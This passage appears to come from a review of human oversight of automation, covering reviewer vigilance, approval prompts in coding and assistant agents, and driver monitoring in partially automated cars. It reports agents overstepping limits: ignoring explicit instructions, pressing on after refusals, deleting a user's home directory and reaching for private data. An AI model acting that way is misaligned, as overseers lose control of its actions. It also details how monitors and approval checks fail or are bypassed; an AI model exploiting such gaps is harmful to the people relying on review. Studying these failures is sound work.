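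Deciding first also takes time, because the person has to do the task before the AI can help. This would defeat the purpose of having an agent write a whole program. A reviewer can still write down a few expectations in advance, such as which files should change or what the result should be for a simple case. In the fruit-fly task that Passi and Singh studied, a biologist who had first noted how to average the flies' speeds could have checked the agent's method against that note.

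Another method is to require reviewers to give a reason before they approve something. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at high-stakes moments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested similar questions with 214 people who were using AI for writing and other office work. The questions were meant to make people reflect and had no right or wrong answers, so they are easy to add to almost any tool, but it's hard for software to distinguish a considered answer from a careless one. Someone who gets the same question 50 times a day will probably start giving a stock reply.

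Rewards and feedback have a larger measured effect. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected 42.3% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They still followed most of the wrong answers. The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback made the difference.

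Immediate feedback is hard to provide at work, because an organisation that knew straight away whether each of the agent's actions was correct would hardly need a reviewer.

### Practising without the tool

Regular work without the tool is the obvious answer to Bainbridge's problem, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it. Half a day a week would take up a tenth of a full-time reviewer's hours. The benefit is less certain, because the case for it rests mainly on evidence that unused skills decline, which doesn't show how much practice would preserve them.

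The evidence that practice helps is better for the narrower skill of spotting a signal. The National Academies describe an experiment in which people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic. Their performance then stayed stable throughout the session, while performance on tasks that needed deliberate thought declined. Unfortunately, judging whether an agent has chosen a sensible method also needs deliberate thought.

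### Planting known errors

An organisation can give reviewers feedback by planting errors in the normal queue, because it knows the right answers. This also makes errors less rare. Airports in many countries do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot it learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall too low have to retrain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that did not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways that affected the results.

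Becker and colleagues ran more tightly controlled experiments. In one, 81 students searched for a rare T or O among similar letters. Each student did 150 ordinary searches, and in one condition the researchers mixed in another 50 that always contained a target. Detection in the ordinary searches rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, cutting misses by a little under a fifth. False alarms stayed very rare. Students took about 5% longer to decide that nothing was there, and they also had a third more searches to do.

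The improvement was mostly limited to the kind of target that the researchers planted most often. In another experiment, when every planted target was of one kind, detection of the other kind did not improve. Eye tracking showed that this happened because people looked first at shapes that resembled the frequently planted target. This suggests that planting deleted files in an AI agent's work would make reviewers better at noticing deleted files but do little to help them notice wrong assumptions.

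Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets. Only one, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, improved detection, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine each case.

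The number of planted errors matters too. Evans and colleagues planted so few that no radiologist recognised a test case as out of place, and the radiologists still missed 30% of the cancers. Planting at that rate measures how often reviewers miss errors but doesn't make them miss fewer. At the rate Becker and colleagues used, 240 of the actions would be tests for a reviewer who checks 960 a day. An organisation could plant fewer, but there is little evidence about how few would still help.

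Planted errors in an agent's work must also be harmless if the reviewer approves them, so software has to block the planted action before it takes effect. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers a break or retraining when they miss planted errors. They warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs have a reason to learn to recognise the planted errors, and a high score would then be weak evidence that they catch real ones.

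### When nobody is present or qualified

All of these remedies need a person who is at work and able to recognise the error. If an agent runs overnight with nobody watching, requiring a written reason would only stop it until someone came back. That may be safe, but it gives up the unattended work the user wanted. Planted errors still have one use here. If nobody catches any of them, the organisation learns that the review it was counting on isn't happening.

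Reviewers who lack the necessary knowledge are harder to help than tired ones. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, pay and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% even without the assistant, because the puzzles required care more than specialist knowledge. A bonus can't make up for not knowing how a particular laboratory measures fruit flies. An unqualified reviewer who has to decide before seeing the AI's answer may decide wrongly, and then have no good way to choose between the two answers. Planting errors and giving feedback can teach reviewers to recognise the kinds of error that were planted, but this is slow and doesn't prepare them for unfamiliar ones.

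An unqualified reviewer helps most by admitting it and passing the case to someone else. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people are less willing to admit they don't know when they have advice from an AI, even if the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy. An organisation therefore can't rely on reviewers to recognise cases beyond their expertise, and has to assign cases to qualified people before the review begins.

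## How people answer the approval prompts of software agents

A coding agent uses approval prompts to ask whoever started the task to allow or refuse an action before taking it. That person may not be qualified to judge the action and is often in the middle of other work. Developers have counted on these prompts as a safeguard, and there are now usage records, surveys and one large experiment on how people answer them.

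### What a prompt shows and what it leaves out

Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Some show less; for example, the default prompt in Manus, a general-purpose agent, is "Allow this action?" with no context. Prompts for file edits are more informative because they often display a diff, which marks the lines the agent would add or remove.

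The user has to work out from the command which files it will read or change, whether the result is reversible, and whether it belongs to the task. The command often doesn't contain that information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever is in the file setup.py, although the prompt doesn't show that file. Another example is `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a program written in Rust, which can also run scripts from outside packages that the program uses. If an attacker has tampered with one of those packages, its script can read the user's login keys. The prompt looks the same whether or not a package has been tampered with, so even an expert reading it carefully can't detect the attack.

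The prompt for a long command can also offer broader permission than the task needs. When a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in one file, Codex asked for permission to run a small script. The script checked that the file existed, prepared an error message, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user could also choose never to be asked again about `sed -i`, the command that made the replacement. That choice could let Codex edit other files without asking.

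A person who refuses an agent's command may object to that command or to the whole approach, and an ordinary approval prompt doesn't record which. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee had refused several requests from an agent during debugging. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals.

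### What the usage figures show

In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on how people use its coding agent, Claude Code. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. Many had also arranged to see fewer of them:

- 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks.
- 62% of users had used that mode at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer.
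- 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad, such as allowing any Python program, and the share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

The 97% covers only the prompts that people saw. It excludes actions that ran under a standing permission or in bypass mode, so users decided on a smaller share of the agent's actions than readers might infer from the figure.

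Anthropic infers from the approval rate that many users click without reading. That may be true, but the rate doesn't prove it, because a careful reviewer of a good agent would also approve almost every action. If one action in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer who stops only harmful actions approves 99.9% of all actions. Claude Code's users refused 3%, presumably in many cases because they wanted something done differently.

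People also say they save their attention for certain requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default (they could choose more than one answer). But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Someone who approves file reads quickly but stops to think about a deletion is using limited attention sensibly, and would still approve nearly everything.

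Scrutinizing only the requests that look dangerous fails when a dangerous request looks harmless, as `python3 setup.py` can. A third of respondents admitted to approval fatigue, which means they became less careful as they answered one prompt after another. The true share is probably higher, since people tend to overstate their own diligence.

### What happened when one prompt was dangerous

Anthropic studied whether the 1,053 paid testers whose results appeared earlier would catch a dangerous command. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study, and they worked with the agent in an environment built for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run that command, because only the text had changed.

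Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. An AI model that Anthropic uses to review agents' actions blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved.

Detection of dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. Approval fatigue probably explains part of the drop, but the experiment can't show how much. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

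The testers also had less reason to be careful than most developers, because they weren't working on their own code and a bad command could not have harmed them. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment, like the one the testers used. Developers on their own machines may well do better. On the other hand, the planted commands were more clearly dangerous than many real ones.

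Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that the automated check would replace manual approval as the default. An independent team should repeat the experiment with developers working on their own projects. But even if those developers caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss nearly half, which is too many for the approval prompt to serve as a main safeguard.

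Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Some reports described confirmed damage, and others described weaknesses or demonstrated attacks. Failures of user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. A few reports involved both.

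These reports can't show how often approval fails, because people rarely post about a bad command they caught. They do suggest that users failing to review commands is a bigger problem than users misjudging the commands they review. A clearer prompt would not have helped a user who had already switched prompts off, but it might have made the user less likely to do so, since Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to switch them off. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeats the point of using an agent to work faster.

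### Reviewing a plan and reviewing an action

Users of Claude Code treat plans very differently from commands. When the agent presented a plan for approval, they rejected it 39% of the time. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it is in ordinary language and describes the work as a whole. It also arrives while the user is still thinking about the task, and it is easy to refuse because the agent has not yet changed anything.

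Developers often reject a plan because they want to improve it, so the contrast with the 3% rejection rate for commands is less striking than it looks. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers described questioning an agent's design choices, asking for more detail and sometimes writing some of the code themselves to show what they wanted. Rejecting a plan in such an exchange is ordinary collaboration. It shows that the user has read the plan, but not that they have caught a dangerous error.

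Plan review also deals with many of the errors that bother developers most. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer asked for (51%). Only 34% said they had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding before the agent writes any code.

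Approving a plan does not make the agent follow it. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated the plan as a faithful record of what the agent did. One checked the plan and the result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." In 56 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent failed to follow explicit instructions. In 28 of these, the agent lost the instructions from its working memory when the software condensed a long session, which could also happen to a plan.

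An agent can also carry out a sound plan with a disastrous command. One agent tried to delete a file named with a tilde (~) and instead deleted the user's home directory, because the tilde is also shorthand for that directory. A reviewer who knew the shorthand could have caught the mistake in the command, but nobody could have caught it in a plan. Reviewing commands alone isn't enough either, because every step can look reasonable while the agent pursues the wrong goal.

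This suggests asking people to approve a plan and then only the few actions that could do serious damage. Developers seem to want something similar. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous. But the software then has to recognise which actions are serious, and it has the same trouble as a person does when a command's effects are hidden.

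### Does supervision change form or disappear?

All this automatic approval has a more favourable interpretation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed their method of supervision, from approving each step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong.

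This is plausible and matches how a good manager treats a competent employee, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Few of the listed reasons relate closely to preventing harm. Some of the increase may also be a side effect of automatic approval, because users who have turned prompts off can't redirect the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. People who stay for 750 sessions also probably differed at the outset from those who gave up after ten.

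Anthropic's records of its own staff fit the favourable interpretation less well. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so staff may have had less to correct.

Wu and colleagues' survey is a better test of whether supervision only changes form, because the same developers answered questions about how they review code and how they approve actions. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give their agents more freedom make up for it elsewhere, such as by adding safeguards or looking harder at the requests they do get. They compared the freedom developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how often they approved seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, more freedom went with more unreviewed approvals.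 More freedom was not associated with greater use of any safeguard.

Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not much more careful about its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures overstate how careless developers are, because they include anyone who was lax about just one of the seven kinds of action. For individual kinds, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for connecting to the internet or outside services.

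The survey relied on self-reports from an unrepresentative sample of developers. It also compared different developers at one time, so it can't rule out that individuals change how they supervise as they gain experience. But it is the most direct test so far, and its results go against the idea that developers compensate.

The evidence on whether developers watch agents at work is mixed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely did. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, possibly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. They put most of their effort into setting up the task and checking the finished code.

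The developers also took shortcuts when checking the code. Many gave it only a quick look, and some deferred to the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One used an agent to ship a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. This developer reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit". Others asked two different agents the same question and were reassured when the answers agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

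Even perfect code review would miss an action that leaves no trace in the code, such as reading a password file or deleting something outside the project. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers kept or audited a log of their agents' actions. The favourable interpretation therefore seems partly right. Developers still supervise the direction of the work and the resulting code, but many have stopped checking individual actions, and little else in their routine would catch a harmful one.

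Telling developers about the dangers may not make them review agents' actions more closely. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who approve freely run into more incidents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did for six of the seven kinds of action.

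Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve without review four of the riskier kinds of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. This may be because a diff gives people something concrete to check, or because careful people are more likely to read diffs.

### Users who cannot read code

Agents that browse the web, shop and send messages ask people who have never used a command line to make similar decisions, such as whether to go ahead with a purchase. These users don't need to understand code if the prompt describes the action in plain language. For example, anyone can understand a request to buy a $25 airport lounge pass, but the user still has to notice that they never asked for one.

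Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people answer approval prompts. The 113 participants were US residents who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond what the tasks required, for example by reading private messages or publicly announcing that the user was travelling.

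Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach while allowing 94.1% of the actions the tasks required. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but plain language may not be the main reason. They answered only 18 prompts, more than a third of which involved overreach, and answering them was their only task. Not all of the overreach was harmful. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. They blocked about two thirds of the other overreach, but 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 12 let it read private messages.

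Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For each, they could tell the assistant to always go ahead, ask first or never act. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action, even though they made their decisions calmly and only once.

The rules themselves caused little of the harm. Participants chose "ask first" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the assistant was about to act. They then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every request individually. Perhaps setting rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because Yan assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules.

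The assistant was a script with no access to anyone's real accounts. People may be more careful with their own money and messages, but they may also become less careful after several months of harmless prompts. Participants reported a similarly high sense of control whichever design they used, even though the group with rules let through considerably more overreach.

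## Drivers who must watch a car that drives itself

A software agent pauses at an approval prompt until someone answers, but a car with partial driving automation keeps moving, and at highway speed its driver may have only seconds to step in.

In these cars, adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed and slows behind slower traffic, lane centring steers, and the driver watches for anything the systems miss. Some systems require hands on the wheel. Ford's BlueCruise also has a hands-free mode for certain mapped highways, but the driver must still watch the road.

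The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't make rules, examined Ford's hands-free driving system, BlueCruise, after two fatal crashes in 2024. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. At high speed the sensors have to identify objects far ahead and can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking hard for no reason would endanger the traffic behind.

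Ford accepted more misses in return for fewer false alarms, which is reasonable if the driver catches what the system misses. But the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit. The cars also had automatic emergency braking, a separate system that can react to stationary vehicles at higher speeds, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of that technology to recognise a stationary vehicle in conditions like those of the two crashes. So the driver was probably the only safeguard against hitting a car stopped on a dark highway.

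### The crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, was traveling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio when it hit a stationary Honda. The Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, and traffic was light. An attentive driver could have seen the Honda from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds before reaching it. A driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes to avoid the Honda. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or steered away.

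The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of no more than 0.4 seconds each.

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode crashed on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. It was travelling at 72.4 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit when it hit a Hyundai, whose driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota. The Hyundai and Toyota drivers both died. Again, neither the Ford's driver nor its software braked or steered away. A picture from the Ford's internal camera, taken two seconds before the impact, shows the driver facing forward and holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

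Both crashes involved a driver who had been drinking. In Philadelphia it was the Ford's driver, whose blood alcohol level the NTSB estimated at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. Cannabis may have made the impairment worse. In San Antonio, police found no sign that the Ford's driver was intoxicated, but the driver of the stopped Honda had about four times the legal limit, which may be why the Honda was standing in a traffic lane.

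San Antonio is therefore the more troubling case for anyone who relies on supervision. The driver appeared sober, had owned the car since it was new and understood how BlueCruise worked. According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

### How the car checks that the driver is watching

Both cars had a driver monitoring system, which is meant to catch exactly this kind of inattention. It worked as follows:

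1. A camera on the steering column films the driver's face. From the eyes and the position of the head, software estimates which part of the car the driver is looking at. Only the windscreen counts as looking at the road.
2. When the driver looks anywhere else, a timer starts.
3. After five seconds the car displays a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, where the warning appears, the chime comes three seconds later.
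4. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert that the driver can feel.
5. If that fails too, the car brakes to about 6 mph or to a complete stop.

The timer resets whenever the driver looks at the windscreen, even for 0.2 seconds. In San Antonio the driver's last three looks at the screen lasted 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, all well under the limit, and each glance at the road reset the timer. The software recorded the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds, with medium to high confidence. Under this rule a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat the pattern for an hour without getting an alert, while watching the road only 4% of the time.

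A stricter timer might not have saved the Honda's driver, because the system had alerted the Ford's driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second alert the Honda was nearly 900 feet ahead, which left time to brake or change lanes. The Ford's driver may have looked up, but three seconds later he was looking at the screen again. An alert can make a driver look at the road, but it can't warn him about something the car has not detected.

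The monitor failed differently in the Philadelphia crash, where it recorded the driver as attentive, with high confidence, although she was drunk and probably using a phone. The camera points at the driver's face from the steering column, so it cannot see an object held between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. When investigators put a volunteer in the same position as the driver, in the same model of car, and asked him to look at a phone held there, the software consistently classified him as looking through the windscreen. Ford had designed the monitor to detect distraction but not drowsiness or impairment.

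Checking for hands on the wheel is an even weaker measure of attention. Cars usually do this by sensing a slight turning force, which a driver can apply while looking at a phone. The NTSB also describes an earlier fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in which Tesla's Autopilot detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes it was on.

Such checks can also interfere with the driving. In interviews reported in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, one Tesla owner "forgot to do the nudging" while listening to music or on a phone call, and the car required the owner to take over. Another found it hard to show that there were hands on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

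### What the investigators recommended and how Ford replied

Better monitoring already exists. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which gives cars safety ratings, sets stricter requirements for its top marks:

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Long look away from the road | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
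| Look at the road needed to reset the count of short looks | No such count; 0.2 seconds resets the only timer | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Detected |

The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, to require monitors that count repeated short glances and recognise when the driver is looking at a phone rather than the road. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars. It also wanted Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to restrict speeding. Ford's cars had a cruise control that followed the posted limit, but drivers did not have to use it with BlueCruise and could set it up to 20 mph over.

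The NTSB also recommended federal guidelines that promote "driver engagement by design", meaning systems that give the driver something to do. It cites research on cars in which driver and software share the steering. These cars stay less precisely in the centre of the lane, but their drivers are more engaged. This suggests that making the automation slightly worse can improve the combined performance of car and driver. The approach works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel, so it conflicts with BlueCruise's main selling point.

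Ford replied that the investigation "found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", WardsAuto reported. This is consistent with the NTSB's findings but does not answer its criticism that Ford designed the monitor to reset its timer after a brief glance. It is up to NHTSA, which can seek a recall, to determine whether that design is a legal defect. NHTSA opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and later upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage.

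In a statement to CarPro, Ford called alcohol impairment "a key factor in these incidents" and promised to consider the recommendations seriously. Alcohol helps explain why one of the Ford drivers did not react, but it does not explain why the other driver also failed to react.

Ford has a fair point that its system compares well with others. The NTSB praised the company for tracking drivers' eyes as well as their hands and for limiting hands-free driving to suitable roads. Two independent rating organisations had also judged BlueCruise favourably against its competitors. The crashes therefore happened with one of the better systems on the market.

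### Drivers who look at a hazard and still hit it

An experiment from the car maker Volvo suggests that some drivers would still crash even if a perfect monitor kept their eyes on the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 people drove on a test track in cars with highly reliable automation that they had to supervise. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the driver had to intervene.

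Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Some drivers also received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their own responsibilities. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking straight at the object. Victor and colleagues concluded that the drivers had expected the car to deal with it and did not understand that they had to act.

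With only 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%. People on a test track may also assume that nobody will let them come to harm, which would make them slower to intervene than on a public road. But they had only half an hour to learn to trust the car, while owners have months. The 28% applies to one difficult situation and is a poor guide to how often supervised cars crash in general, but it is strong evidence that watching the road is not enough.

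Drivers who do act tend to act late. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people using hands-free automation made their first relevant manoeuvre later than people driving manually, and had less time left before a collision. When driving manually, most people responded to hazards in advance. Anticipating hazards is part of ordinary driving, but a person who is only checking on the car may have less reason to do it.

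In the earlier formula, driver monitoring mainly increases r, the share of dangerous moments that the driver looks at. The Volvo experiment found a weakness in d, because drivers did not recognise that they needed to step in. Late reactions lower s, the share of recognised problems that the driver can still correct. Even if a monitor kept drivers' eyes on the road all the time, d and s would still be well below 100%.

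Enforcing attention therefore probably makes a supervised car safer, since a driver who is looking at a screen can't respond to anything on the road, but it does not make the car safe. Victor and colleagues recommend either building automation that does not rely on the driver or making it unmistakable that the system is an assistant and the driver is in charge. Ford's hands-free mode does neither, because it relies on drivers while relieving them of nearly all the visible work.

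### How drivers adapt to the system and its alerts

Experience with a car can weaken supervision further. The NTSB describes several studies of this, some from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers. In one, owners of cars from three manufacturers said they were more likely to do other things when partial automation was on, and believed that this was safer than doing the same things while driving manually. All of the systems required constant supervision, but between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving.

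Drivers also seem to treat alerts as a normal part of the journey. In a study of people using a system that required hands on the wheel, the first hands-off warning came every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph. Drivers who are warned that often can fall into the habit of briefly touching the wheel in response, much as people click through frequent approval prompts. The average does not show whether drivers watched the road more carefully after each warning.

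Better automation may make this worse. According to research the NTSB cites, drivers did more unrelated tasks with a manufacturer's later system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with its earlier one. The driver in Philadelphia may also have learned where to hold a phone without setting off an alert. The NTSB thought the way she probably held it suggested this, but could not interview her.

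### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

The case for these systems is that a person supervising a capable car imperfectly may still be safer than one driving without assistance. People who drive manually also look at their phones, drink and miss stopped vehicles. CleanTechnica (2024) reports that drivers using adaptive cruise control tailgate less and change lanes less often. If lane centring also kept drivers from drifting off the road, the two systems together could save lives even with an inattentive driver.

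Early insurance data seemed to support this. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organisation of IIHS, analysed claims for Nissans with ProPILOT Assist, the company's partial automation system. It found early signs that the system was preventing crashes and reducing losses, but said more research was needed to understand why.

Later HLDI results, reported by CleanTechnica, were less encouraging. Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, but adding adaptive cruise control or ProPILOT Assist brought no further benefit.

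Insurance claims include many minor low-speed bumps, which could hide a benefit on highways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system*, therefore looked at crashes that partial automation ought to prevent, in which a car hits the one in front or leaves its lane. The study used police reports from 17 states on the same Nissans and on BMWs from 2013 to 2017. The BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly lower crash rates than those with only a system to prevent lane departures.

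The Nissans with ProPILOT Assist crashed less on highways, but they also crashed less on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or below, where drivers would rarely have used the system. Something else must explain at least part of the difference, such as the kind of person who buys the better-equipped version. IIHS (2024) concluded that partial automation was "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" rather than a safety technology.

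As the trade magazine Automotive Fleet notes, neither study could determine whether the system was on at the time of a crash. If owners seldom used it, even a large benefit would be hard to detect. The cars are also old, and newer systems may perform better. The results do not show that partial automation makes driving more dangerous, but they give no good reason to consider it a safety improvement.

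A manufacturer could instead compare crashes per mile with the system on against the average for all driving. That would make the system look safer than it is, because drivers use it mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. It would also compare newer cars that have emergency braking with older ones that don't. A fairer test would compare similar drivers in the same model on the same roads, with the system on and off, and would count crashes just after the driver took over against the system.

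Manufacturers may also miss some of the crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB after a month. The board found that the federal database of such crashes is probably incomplete, and recommended that new cars automatically notify the manufacturer of them.

The 8% reduction in claims came from features such as emergency braking, where the person drives and the software monitors for mistakes. This keeps the driver involved and leaves the monotonous monitoring to the software. Partial automation reverses these roles, so the driver has to monitor the software while it drives.

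### The investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can follow a route on city streets and highways, but Tesla classifies it as partial automation. In December 2023, the company agreed to recall two million vehicles to add safeguards to its driver assistance, according to CBT News.

NHTSA has since opened two broad investigations of FSD. The first, opened in October 2024, concerns driving in fog, sun glare and dust. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that it began with four crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian. In 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering 3.2 million cars. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that NHTSA was examining nine crashes and had found that the system failed to detect poor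 visibility and did not alert drivers until just before impact. In several cases FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla told NHTSA that a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes, but the agency was not convinced that updates had solved the problem. Tesla also acknowledged that limits in its data may have caused it to underreport crashes.

Drivers are a poor backup for a car's cameras in fog or glare, because these conditions impair the driver's view too, and both are likely to miss the same things. If a warning comes just before impact, the driver has no time to make up for the car's failure.

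NHTSA opened the second investigation in October 2025 to examine traffic violations such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. It covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a car using FSD entered a junction against a red light and hit another vehicle. The reports show that drivers do not always prevent such errors, but they can't show how often drivers succeed, because nobody reports the red lights at which the driver braked in time.

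In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, reports that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), released in July, confirmed that he had engaged FSD. But data from the car showed that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

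The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. The driver said he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*, but his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". He may have pressed the pedal deliberately, by mistake or while unconscious. In any of these cases, the dangerous input came from the driver, who was supposed to keep the car safe.

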